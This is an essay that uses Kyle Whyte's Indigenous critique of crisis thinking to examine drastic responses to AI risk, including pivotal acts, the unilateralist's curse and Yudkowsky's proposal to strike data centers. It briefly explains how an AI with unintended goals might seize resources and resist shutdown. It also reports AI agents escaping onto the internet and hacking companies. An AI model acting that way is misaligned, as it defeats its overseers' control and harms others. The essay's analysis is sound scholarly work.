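# Drastic Measures against AI Catastrophe and the Indigenous Critique of Crisis Thinking

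## What Indigenous critics mean by crisis epistemology

In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), Kyle Whyte gave the name "crisis epistemology" to a way of knowing the world in which people treat the present as new and urgent, and so come to excuse harm. Whyte is a professor in the University of Michigan's School for Environment and Sustainability, affiliated with philosophy, and an enrolled member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation (University of Michigan CV, 2026). He developed the idea from the history of colonialism and disputes over climate policy, in which governments and companies have taken or damaged Indigenous land in the name of stopping a global emergency.

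Some writers on artificial intelligence now call for an emergency response too. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Do such proposals repeat the pattern Whyte describes, in which people use a crisis to excuse harming others without consulting them, or do they differ in who must bear the burdens?

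### Why some people expect superintelligence to kill everyone

Yudkowsky fears superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals by hand, so a system can score well in training while tending towards a goal nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more energy, materials and computers and nobody switches it off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore tend, without any malice, to take over resources that people need to live and to block anyone who tried to stop it. Because it could out-plan its opponents, they would probably get no second attempt. According to a writer in the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence not properly aligned with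 human values would, by default, kill all humans.

People can reject this at several points. Training might instil the intended goals well enough. Weaker systems might fail first, in ways that leave time to correct the method, or no single system might ever get far enough ahead of everybody else. The worry does have prominent support. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a statement signed by some of the field's top experts, which reads in part "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A writer in the magazine Noema objected that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the harsher charge that the story owes very little to scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors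 of power".

Those critics doubt that the danger is real, or at least how it ranks among other dangers. Whyte's argument differs because it applies even when the danger is real.

### How a crisis comes to excuse harm

Whyte writes that people who carry out colonialism often imagine that a crisis makes their wrongful actions defensible and allows them to suspend certain concerns about justice and morality. Some of these crises existed mainly in the minds of those who acted on them. In the 19th and 20th centuries, for example, US missionaries and teachers thought it acceptable to break up Indigenous families because they believed they were saving souls and averting a spiritual catastrophe.

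On this account, people see a state of affairs as a crisis because they automatically assume that something horribly harmful or inequitable is imminent. The threat seems so complex or so new that they feel they must look for solutions at once, and in a different way than before.

People who think in terms of crisis tell what Whyte calls a presentist narrative. By a narrative he means the way someone puts past, present and future together and conveys the result to others. It is presentist when it favors a certain conception of the present as a means of gaining power or protecting privilege. The people who tell it become so concerned with how new the crisis is that they don't question their own perspective or the social position it comes from. Whyte thinks this abuse can happen even when the people responsible would swear they had the best of intentions.

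He examines two presumptions in this narrative and notes that there are others. The first, unprecedentedness, is the presumption that the past holds few usable lessons for the present crisis. His example is the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts in the Arctic, the Pacific Northwest and the Gulf of Mexico, which journalists, scientists and politicians have presented as the first of its kind in the United States. The erosion may be new, but the US government has been resettling Indigenous peoples since at least the 19th century. It has forced tribes hundreds of miles to Indian Territory in what is now Oklahoma, shrunk vast homelands into reservations and moved families into large cities. Anyone who treats climate resettlement as unprecedented overlooks what those removals did and what Indigenous peoples learned from resisting and surviving them.

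Urgency is the presumption that people must respond quickly. Those who accept it come to regard certain harms of the response as unfortunate but acceptable, or never seriously consider ethics. Whyte quotes Jonathan Logan of the campaign group Extinction Rebellion, who told a journalist in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." Whyte responds by asking where the better environmental future lies for an Indigenous people that a forest conservation project has driven from its land.

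Haste also affects what kind of harm people do. In *Time as Kinship*, Whyte (2021) compares climate policy to playing chess against the clock. As time runs down, Whyte narrows his attention and falls back on strategies he takes for granted, without time to ask how he learned them or whether they are any good. Without a clock, he can consider more moves and even consult other people. One strategy that powerful states and corporations take for granted is acting on Indigenous land without Indigenous consent. A hurried planner may therefore harm Indigenous people without ever deciding to sacrifice anybody, by doing what planners in that country have always done.

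### Who paid, who gained and who was asked

Celilo Falls was a major Indigenous fishery until the 1950s, when The Dalles Dam opened in Oregon and flooded it. Whyte groups the dam with others that flooded Seneca and Lakota land, and traces them to a belief that the United States needed energy and irrigation to meet the threat of the Soviet Union. The country benefited, while the people who fished at the falls bore the loss. A US senator thanked "our Indian friends" for "a great donation", which he also called the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew". Donations are voluntary, but Whyte does not report that the fishing peoples chose to give up the falls, though he also does not discuss what officials asked them beforehand. The speech shows that a politician could publicly acknowledge the full loss and still consider it justified by national security.

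A century earlier, the emergency was damaged soil. Intensive farming had harmed soil chemistry in parts of Europe and North America, and guano, the droppings of seabirds, could restore it. According to Whyte, European and American colonialism in South America forced Chinese workers, among others, to dig guano for export in terrible conditions, and the digging devastated the islands where the birds lived. In 1856 Congress passed the Guano Islands Act, which let Americans seize any island, rock or key that held guano and was "not within the lawful jurisdiction of any other Government". Whyte does not say that the forced labor took place on islands seized under the Act, so the law and the labor are better read as two responses to the same shortage. The passage Whyte quotes from the Act makes an exception only for other governments' territory. Guano benefited the farmers whose methods had caused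 the crisis, along with their customers. The laborers had done nothing to exhaust the soil, and they had no say in the remedy.

The third case comes from climate policy itself. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation called FACE and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus at Mount Elgon National Park in Uganda to offset the carbon dioxide emissions of Dutch energy utilities. Whyte takes the account of what followed from Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge. After the government declared the park in 1993, the wildlife authority violently forced residents out, and they moved into caves and into mosques in neighboring villages. Park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. Villagers lost the income from their land and crops, and the authorities barred them from grazing animals or gathering food in the forest. The project's coordinators said the plantation had improved local lives, but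 the Benet, the Indigenous people of the mountain, said the opposite. Dutch utilities gained the offset, while the people who lost their homes had emitted next to nothing. However, the evictions followed the creation of the park, and the account does not separate the role of carbon offsetting from that of conservation.

Whyte tells each of these stories in a few sentences, as illustrations. They are good evidence that the pattern occurs in very different settings, with good and bad motives, and over more than a century. But he did not set out to collect cases where people responded to an emergency without repeating the pattern, so the stories don't show how often that happens.

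### Why proof of the danger does not answer the charge

The problems in the guano and Mount Elgon cases were real. Exhausted soil grows less food, and carbon dioxide warms the planet. Whyte readily accepts that a crisis can be real. He describes a crisis that people believe in, "whether real, genuine, or perceived", and says that the relocation of Indigenous families to US cities "was an actual crisis for those who experienced it".

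Poverty on reservations is perhaps Whyte's clearest example of a true emergency with a bad response. The Meriam Report of 1928 declared an emergency over the effects of poverty on Indigenous peoples and partly blamed US land policy. One response, under John Collier at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, was the Indian Reorganization Act of the 1930s, which replaced many forms of tribal government with a single corporate model and made it easier to lease land to extractive industries. Whyte grants that Collier is hard to judge and that some people credit the policies of the time with restoring some self-determination. But he argues that the undisputed poverty helped US society extend its control over Indigenous peoples while appearing to be their ally.

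Applied to AI, the criticism would still apply even if someone proved beyond doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone. The proof would not settle what they may do to other people in response, or whose position that response protects.

An obvious reply is that extinction would also kill the people whom the response harms, so they too have an interest in speed. Whyte comes closest to addressing this when quoting the Syilx writer Jeannette Armstrong, who holds that humans have a responsibility to take care of the land and that if they cannot live up to it, "we won't be here". Whyte calls this attitude realism. Armstrong faces the possible end of humanity without treating it as permission to rush. But the danger Armstrong describes comes from failed responsibilities, so repairing them is also the way to avoid it. A superintelligence built by one company could kill people who had kept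 every obligation they had, and good relationships would protect them only if those relationships somehow reached the company. Whyte's essay does not address that difference because it is not about such a case.

### Coordination, and what it refuses to trade

Whyte's alternative is an epistemology of coordination. People who know the world this way expect constant change, including drastic change, and judge their situation more by the state of their relationships than by how much time is left. The relationships that matter are kinship relationships, by which Whyte means moral bonds of mutual responsibility that let people act together, whether or not they are family. His main examples of these bonds are care, consent and reciprocity. In one case he describes, a mentor and a student can take on harder problems together as trust and consent grow between them, but may find it difficult to build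 either quickly in a workplace with a history of oppression. Whyte allows that such bonds can extend to diplomacy between societies.

Two of the essay's sources illustrate this. In an Anishinaabe story that Basil Johnston recorded, animals feed, shelter and work for humans until the abuse becomes too much and the animals meet to win their freedom. The ecological crisis in the story is a broken relationship from the start. In the mid-20th century, the US government relocated many Indigenous families to cities. Susan Lobo describes households there, led by women Lobo calls urban clan mothers, that gave newcomers beds, food, health advice and a link to their home communities. Whyte reads these households as an emergency response that worked because people could call on bonds of responsibility, including with people from other tribes.

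Whyte then departs most sharply from emergency politics by claiming that people who think in terms of coordination do not trade kinship relationships for quick action. In *Time as Kinship*, he concludes that nobody can first work out technically how to cut carbon and then consider whether the people affected will consent. Consent has to be part of the design, because a planner who adds it at the end has already chosen the site, the technology and the deadline, leaving the affected people little to decide except whether to oppose the project.

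Whyte acknowledges that this refusal has a drawback. Kinship relationships "cannot be established overnight", and he gives no assurance that ecosystems won't collapse while people build them. He presents this as a reason to start on the relationships now, and in *Time as Kinship* he writes of taking urgent action to establish or repair them. He therefore objects to urgent action that neglects the relationships on which a just response depends, rather than to urgency itself.

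### The speed of consent

In *Too late for indigenous climate justice*, Whyte (2020) reports that people in the Indigenous climate justice movement agree resolutely that stopping dangerous climate change is urgent. But he argues that consent, trust, accountability and reciprocity between Indigenous peoples and other societies are in such poor condition that a "relational tipping point" has already passed, ahead of the ecological one. Repairing these relationships may take too long to halt certain dangers. Taken literally, this is a large concession to those who favor drastic measures, because it implies that sometimes there may be no response that is both fast enough and just.

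His later work is more hopeful. He now makes the factual argument that consent can make action faster. One early example is Mareña Renovables, a wind farm that developers planned for the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. It was meant to be the largest in Latin America and to prevent the emission of 879,000 tons of greenhouse gases. As Whyte tells it, Indigenous residents objected to the desecration of their land and to threats against those who spoke up, and the project ended in 2018, in large part because its backers had disregarded the residents' rights. Many people in the region did not oppose wind power, but they wanted a share of the benefits and a collective say. Because the plan was hurried, they had to fight it, and it prevented no emissions.

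By 2024 Whyte had a phrase for the alternative, climate action at the speed of consent, meaning action that moves only as fast as the people affected agree to it. The organizers' account of a lecture he gave that February, the UBC Centre for Climate Justice's *Recap*, says he argued that Indigenous consent can mobilize whole networks of communities, and asked whether anyone can deal with the climate crisis until people repair "the consent crisis". In Overthink's *Climate Action with Kyle Whyte*, an interview given after the UN climate conference of November 2025, he complains that people have come to think of consent as a restriction on quick action, and says that "in a lot of ways the consent way is faster". He argues that when officials impose forestry schemes in a hurry, the public distrusts the projects and the resulting uproar delays them. The Yurok Tribe of California moved carefully,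 won support from its own community and outsiders, and regained forest that now stores carbon and protects a salmon river.

One success and one failure cannot settle whether consent is generally faster. Nobody knows how long a consensual wind farm in Oaxaca would have taken, or whether the residents would have agreed to one at all. *Speed and Justice in a Renewable Energy Transition* (Steel, Vásquez-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) starts from this uncertainty. Its main example is the Thacker Pass lithium mine in Nevada, which the US government approved in 2021 and which a lawsuit by Paiute and Shoshone nations held up until 2023. Honest negotiation over those two years might or might not have produced an agreement.

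Steel and colleagues then compare two mistakes planners could make. In the first, planners skip a fair process because they believe it would cause delay, when it would have been just as quick. They commit an injustice and save no time. In the second, planners follow a fair process because they believe it will cause no delay, but it does. The outcome is still fairer, and if the delay is short, that may be better overall. Because the first mistake always leaves things worse and the second only sometimes does, Steel and colleagues conclude that anyone who says speed requires injustice to marginalized people should have to produce very strong evidence.

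They accept that the argument fails if a fair process would be disastrously slower. One of them, Kian Mintz-Woo, has argued elsewhere that waiting for fundamental economic change would delay climate policy disastrously. Those who think superintelligence is a few years away will say that their case is also an exception. They may be right, but on this reasoning they would have to show that asking people takes too long, and a general sense that time is short would not be enough.

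### Five questions for an emergency measure

Whyte suggests that his speculations may be relevant to crises other than the environmental ones he discusses, but he does not apply them to AI. No journal article dated 2012 or later on his University of Michigan CV has AI in its title. Irwin and White's *Decolonising Technological Futures* comes closer, with a dialogue that discusses Māori experience of colonialism alongside the physicist Max Tegmark's writing on AI. The five questions below, and their application to proposals to stop AI, are therefore an interpretation of Whyte's essay, not a checklist he wrote.

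1. Do supporters treat the danger as having no precedent? A danger can be new while the response is old. Human extinction has never happened, but governments have a long record with bombing, embargoes and prohibition, and supporters of a drastic measure can consult it or ignore it. The destruction of a society is also less novel to some people than to others: Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, points out that Indigenous peoples come to climate change having already lived through colonial upheaval.

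2. Does haste excuse harm? The thing to look for is a cost that supporters admit and then dismiss because time is short, as Logan did with social justice. Harms that they never discuss count too, and are harder to find.

3. Who pays? Costs include deaths, lost land and income, and benefits that people will now never receive. It also matters whether those who pay had any part in creating the danger. The guano laborers had none.

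4. Who consented? Telling people about a plan is different from asking them, and a state's agreement is different from that of the people who live in it. At Mount Elgon a Ugandan public authority was a partner in the plantation, and the Benet were its victims. For Indigenous peoples the UN standard is free, prior and informed consent.

5. Whose power does the response keep? People caught up in a crisis, Whyte argues, become obsessed with saving the current state of affairs, which is what many Indigenous peoples are trying to get beyond. He is suspicious of rescuers as well. In For The Wild's *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change* he takes offense at the idea that people who built their careers on the advantages of the fossil fuel economy should expect, within a single generation, to become the heroes who saved the environment. The same suspicion could fall on an AI company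 that offers to protect the world from AI.

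## One group acting for everyone: the pivotal act

The most literal way for an AI company to protect the world from AI would be to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People usually imagine a small group doing this with the help of its own powerful AI. The best-known argument for a pivotal act is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Most of the essay gives reasons to expect that nobody will safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It presents a pivotal act as what a developer would have to accomplish for humanity to survive.

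### How the argument reaches a single act

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that weaker and weaker organizations become able to build lethal AI, because the chips that train it are all over the world and researchers keep publishing better methods. He supposes that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. In his view, if all the big developers held back together, they would only postpone the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

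If a careful developer builds an AI too weak to hurt anybody, a less careful rival could still destroy the world six months later. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but can't prevent this. So the careful developer has to stop its rivals, who are about as strong as it is and don't want to stop. That requires an AI that can do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and such an AI is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that a harmlessly weak AI could perform and that would still hold off every rival. He concludes that while only one or a few developers have powerful AI, they must align it, meaning get it to do what they intend without killing everyone, and then use it to stop everybody else.

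Yudkowsky's argument leaves out the consent of two groups. The first is rival developers, whose refusal to stop is one of his premises, since nobody would need to force them if they agreed. The second is everyone outside the industry. He goes from the claim that the big developers won't all hold back for good to the claim that one of them must act, without asking whether anyone else might have a say. He seems to know that the public would say no, since he writes that all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss in politics, and that he expects them to stay there.

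His stock example is "burn all GPUs", the chips used for most AI training. He says he doesn't advocate this, because an AI that hunted down every GPU would have to operate in an enormous variety of places, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because it slightly overstates how much power a real pivotal act would need. This lets him ask whether a proposed safety method would work on an AI that strong, without having to defend a particular plan in public. But he concedes that he can disown the example only because it is an overestimate, and that burning the chips would be the right answer if nothing smaller would do.

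The example also has a practical flaw. Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy for years, points out in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that everyone would start making new chips the next day. Wei Dai adds that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind and kept it secret, but suspects that this task has similar problems. If so, a successful act could not be a single event, because whoever carried it out would have to keep people from rebuilding, perhaps for decades.

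### Critch's objections, and the replies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch attacked the idea some weeks before *AGI Ruin* appeared. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he reports meeting at least a dozen people who argued in earnest that the first developer with safe AI should shut down all the others by force. He accepts their premises that the technology could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He rejects their conclusion because the developer does not have to do everything itself. On the way to powerful AI, it will probably produce other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help bring in regulation.

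He also thinks that intending a pivotal act does damage long before anyone can carry it out. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or, eventually, with each other. Because staff move between companies, rivals will hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder to get powerful AI first. If the company still gets there first, its staff will feel pressure to use the technology quickly, before anyone can stop them. The plan would thus cause some of the recklessness that its supporters cite to justify it.

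Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to do it. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he distinguishes an outcome from the act that brings it about. Suppose the world needs a network of devices that can shut down computers running an out-of-control AI. One institution could impose the network on everybody, or many states and companies could each design, build and install parts of it. Critch thinks the shared process would be safer because it would happen piece by piece and not alarm everyone at once, though he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

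Yudkowsky replied under the second essay that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. Another commenter asked whether a system based in the United States would strike a suspected AI in China or Russia, and how often it would be wrong.

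A large number of participants doesn't amount to consent. A hundred governments could agree on a network that their own citizens, or the citizens of a country that stayed out, had never accepted. Still, a state that has to install its part of the network can refuse or bargain, which nobody can do when a single company acts by surprise.

Other critics of Critch said that he had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. One commenter on his first essay wrote that supporters of pivotal acts know outsiders could help in principle but don't expect to convince bodies like the United Nations. The commenter added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Whether such bodies can be convinced is probably the crux between the two sides, and it is partly a factual question on which evidence has since come in. In the discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a commenter objects to the term itself,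 arguing that it nudges people towards heroic actions, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

### The unilateralist's curse

Critch worries about the effects of planning a pivotal act. The decision to carry one out is also suspect for a statistical reason, even if everyone who could make it is careful and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any of several people or groups could take an action alone, and each decides by its own estimate of whether the action would do good. The most optimistic one then decides for all of them. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century. The grazier Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas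 of farmland.

Suppose that ten groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would be harmful, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one acts. For n groups with an error probability of e, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − e)^n. To reduce the risk for ten groups to 5 percent, each would have to cut its error rate to about half a percent.

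The 5 percent is only an illustration, as nobody has measured such a rate. Bostrom and colleagues derive the error rate from how bad the action is. In their model, each group estimates the action's value with some random error, and goes wrong when the error makes a harmful action look good. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each group goes wrong about 16 percent of the time, and with only four groups the chance that at least one acts is about half. Few groups will misjudge an action whose harm is much larger than the typical error. But the effects of a pivotal act would be extremely hard to estimate, so the errors could be very large.

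This reasoning depends on several assumptions: the groups all want the common good, their mistakes are independent, one group is enough to bring the action about, and the action's value does not depend on who takes it. Critch would deny the last assumption. Independence is also doubtful for AI developers, who read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful act would fall from 40 percent to 5, but they couldn't correct the mistake by consulting one another. There may also be only one group with the necessary AI at first, in which case the curse does not arise and the risk is that group's own chance of being wrong. With Yudkowsky's leader and five followers, each with the same 5 percent chance of error, the chance of a harmful act would be about 26 percent.

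The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking their superintelligence is safe, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will release a lethal system. The same arithmetic counts against any agreement that needs everyone's signature, because one mistaken refusal can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, so the curse does not support a rule that nothing may happen until everyone agrees.

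"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could start by sharing their information and reasoning. If they still disagree, each could ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a group that knows of three others like it should act only when its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Or the groups could keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium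 held until a conference in 1975 produced guidelines.

It is less clear who should vote. The simplest rule is to give a vote to everyone able to take the action, but Bostrom and colleagues note that this can give the wrong people control. Two of three capable groups might favor an action that millions of affected people oppose. People who thought the action a bad idea may also never have developed the ability to take it, so they would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, but it is the main question for a pivotal act, because a vote among AI companies would exclude nearly everyone the act affects.

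Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not favor their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record is also less reassuring about pivotal acts than about leaks. Other people could have dealt with the consequences if Ellsberg had been wrong, but on Yudkowsky's own account, a failed pivotal act might leave nobody alive to do so.

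### From pivotal acts to treaties

Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now works toward an international agreement, a change it explained in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Until recently it had placed more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI, because a worldwide halt would obviously be hard to negotiate and enforce. Then it lost hope that anyone would solve the technical alignment problem in time, while the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan was even less likely to succeed.

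This bears on the dispute with Critch, because the institute itself says that supporters of pivotal acts had been somewhat too pessimistic about persuading outsiders. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in 2023. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he later told the New York Times that only an effective international treaty shutting AI down would make his 2025 book a success. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same site, argues that any country that understood the danger would want to sign and help with enforcement. In 2022 Yudkowsky had assumed that rivals would refuse. MIRI (2026) was still arguing for a ban this May.

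But MIRI changed its strategy because it revised its estimate of what would work. It did not say that acting without consent would have been wrong, though Wei Dai comes close to saying so. He mainly criticizes an older plan, from around 2013, for MIRI to build a "Friendly AI" that would alter the world, but he thinks most of his objections also apply to pivotal acts. He objects that the plan would have given a small group world-altering power, and that most of the world would not have trusted the group with it if they had known. In the ensuing debate, one participant doubts that MIRI meant to carry out the plan itself rather than advise whoever got there first, but cannot rule it out.

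Others still defend a pivotal act in principle. One thinks that nobody should build such AI, but that if somebody is going to anyway, perhaps a group with a properly tested solution should go first and use it, despite serious concerns about governance and concentrated power. Another argues that a more democratic project would have a better procedure but probably no better result. A third also calls an international ban a pivotal act, but used that broadly, the term no longer distinguishes one group's decision from an agreement among many.

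Recent events have made it look harder for a developer to keep a powerful AI under its control, which is the central premise of a pivotal act. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies this summer. This autumn, people argued over a much milder unilateral step, in which an AI company pauses its own work and uses no force against its rivals. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) defends calls for AI companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) favors a version in which one company stops its own research and resumes if the others don't follow.

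### The five questions put to the pivotal act

Yudkowsky treats the danger as unprecedented in at least one respect. People usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but he thinks the first serious failure with AI would kill everyone. He may be right, but small groups have overridden other people in order to save them before. The US missionaries who broke up Indigenous families also believed they were averting a catastrophe. Yudkowsky does not consider how such attempts turned out for the people they were meant to save when he argues for a pivotal act.

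He uses the need for haste to excuse a great deal of harm. He writes that he would accept an AI that carried out the task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He says this to show how little he is asking for, and anyone who shares his belief that the alternative is near-certain extinction could accept the same odds for themselves. But the group would estimate those odds itself, and the people who might die could not check its estimate.

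A group that destroyed the world's AI chips would harm rival companies and everyone who depends on those chips for science, medicine or ordinary work. Most of these people did no more to create the danger than the guano laborers did to exhaust the soil. But unlike the farmers who bought the guano, the people carrying out a pivotal act would share the worst of the risk, since a failure could kill them too.

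A pivotal act would go ahead without the consent of anyone outside the group. It fails this test more completely than the plantation at Mount Elgon, where a Ugandan public authority was at least a partner. The group could not easily ask for consent first, because a rival that heard of the plan could prepare for it or strike first. Critch's shared process would bring in states and companies, but he does not say how the people living in those states would be asked for their consent.

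The act would take power from most AI developers and from every government that wanted its own AI, so it would not preserve the current order in the way Whyte describes. It would protect and greatly strengthen the position of whichever developer was ahead at the time. If the group then had to keep others from rebuilding, it would also decide when, if ever, anyone else could develop AI again.

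## The 2023 TIME article and force against data centers

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky replied in TIME on March 29. He thought a pause was better than nothing, but he didn't sign the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. So he asked for a much longer stop, enforced by governments.

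### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce AI models. He would make no exception for governments or armed forces. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. He was tempted to exempt AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but he would give up that exemption if it complicated the agreement.

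Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, for example, regulators would have to halve the cap every year just to keep AI from improving. After ten years, the cap would be about a thousandth of its original level. Governments would also track every GPU sold and quickly make agreements with each other to keep the banned work from moving abroad.

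The most controversial passage deals with countries that don't join the agreement. If intelligence showed that one of them was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to say openly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI has priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He did not say how much risk, how reliable the intelligence would have to be, or who would check it.

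### What he meant about nuclear weapons

The article got attention quickly, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Some coverage was hostile. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* told readers that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology".

Yudkowsky denied this on March 31. He had meant that the allies should destroy the data center with conventional weapons even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The nuclear risk in his proposal was that the other country might retaliate, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His published words fit this reading, because he wrote about running a risk of nuclear exchange and never proposed starting one.

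VICE had a better case for its headline. Anyone who puts preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange thinks nuclear war would be the lesser evil. The magazine also argued that China or the United States would go to war if the other bombed a data center on its soil. That is probably true as things stand, but Yudkowsky was imagining a world in which both countries had joined the agreement.

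Yudkowsky explained his bluntness by arguing that both world wars began partly because governments did not make clear what they would fight over. If the United States, Britain and China believed that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone, they might bomb it even if they were sure that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons, so Russia should know this in advance. He added that the warning would matter just as much if the allies were wrong about the danger. He is right that a clear threat makes an accidental war less likely, but it does nothing for the people who are bombed if the allies are mistaken.

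### State force and violence by individuals

Other readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered on March 30 that all law ultimately rests on force and that honest people admit the harm this involves. To enforce a treaty, he wrote, governments may need "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war that kills people outright". He also thought that threatening such things is morally not very different from doing them, even if the threat works and is never carried out. But he insisted on distinguishing lawful from unlawful force, while allowing that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force can occasionally be right.

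Yudkowsky returned to the subject after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he argues that in a well-run state, official force is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't come for them, but nobody has that assurance about attacks by private people.

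He also argues that individual violence would not work. If an AI company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips it had planned to buy, and if a researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 percent of humanity. Only a rule that applies everywhere could prevent superintelligence, and only states can enforce one. This argument is more useful than a purely moral one because it also applies to someone desperate enough to ignore morality.

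One commenter under the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. Governments make exceptions to their own rules and prosecute selectively. In the English Civil War, the commenter argued, Parliament was defending norms that the king had broken. An airstrike raises a further problem, because some people who can predict it may be unable to avoid it. A government that receives a warning can shut its data center down, but a technician working there or a family living nearby may know about the warning and be unable to make the government comply.

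### Countries that never signed

The phrase "outside the agreement" is the hardest part of the proposal to defend, because a country that never signed has not broken a promise. Yudkowsky now also writes of a "noncompliant datacenter", which naturally describes a site in a country that signed and then cheated.

Yudkowsky's defenders compare his plan to government efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They say treaties need enforcement, and he was only being frank about what that could involve. They add that a country building biological weapons could not expect to be left alone merely because it had not joined the convention that bans them. In their view, diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and a small country facing every major power would probably give in before anyone launched a missile.

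Unlike the agreement Yudkowsky proposes, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and no coalition bombed them for it. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most international agreements work this way and that his proposal was "extraordinary". A note to the draft treaty on the website of his 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists the same countries as gaps in the nuclear regime. According to the note, the world cannot allow such a gap for superintelligence, because a single one would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. The nuclear precedent therefore supports inspections and export controls, but Yudkowsky has to justify strikes on outsiders by the size of the danger.

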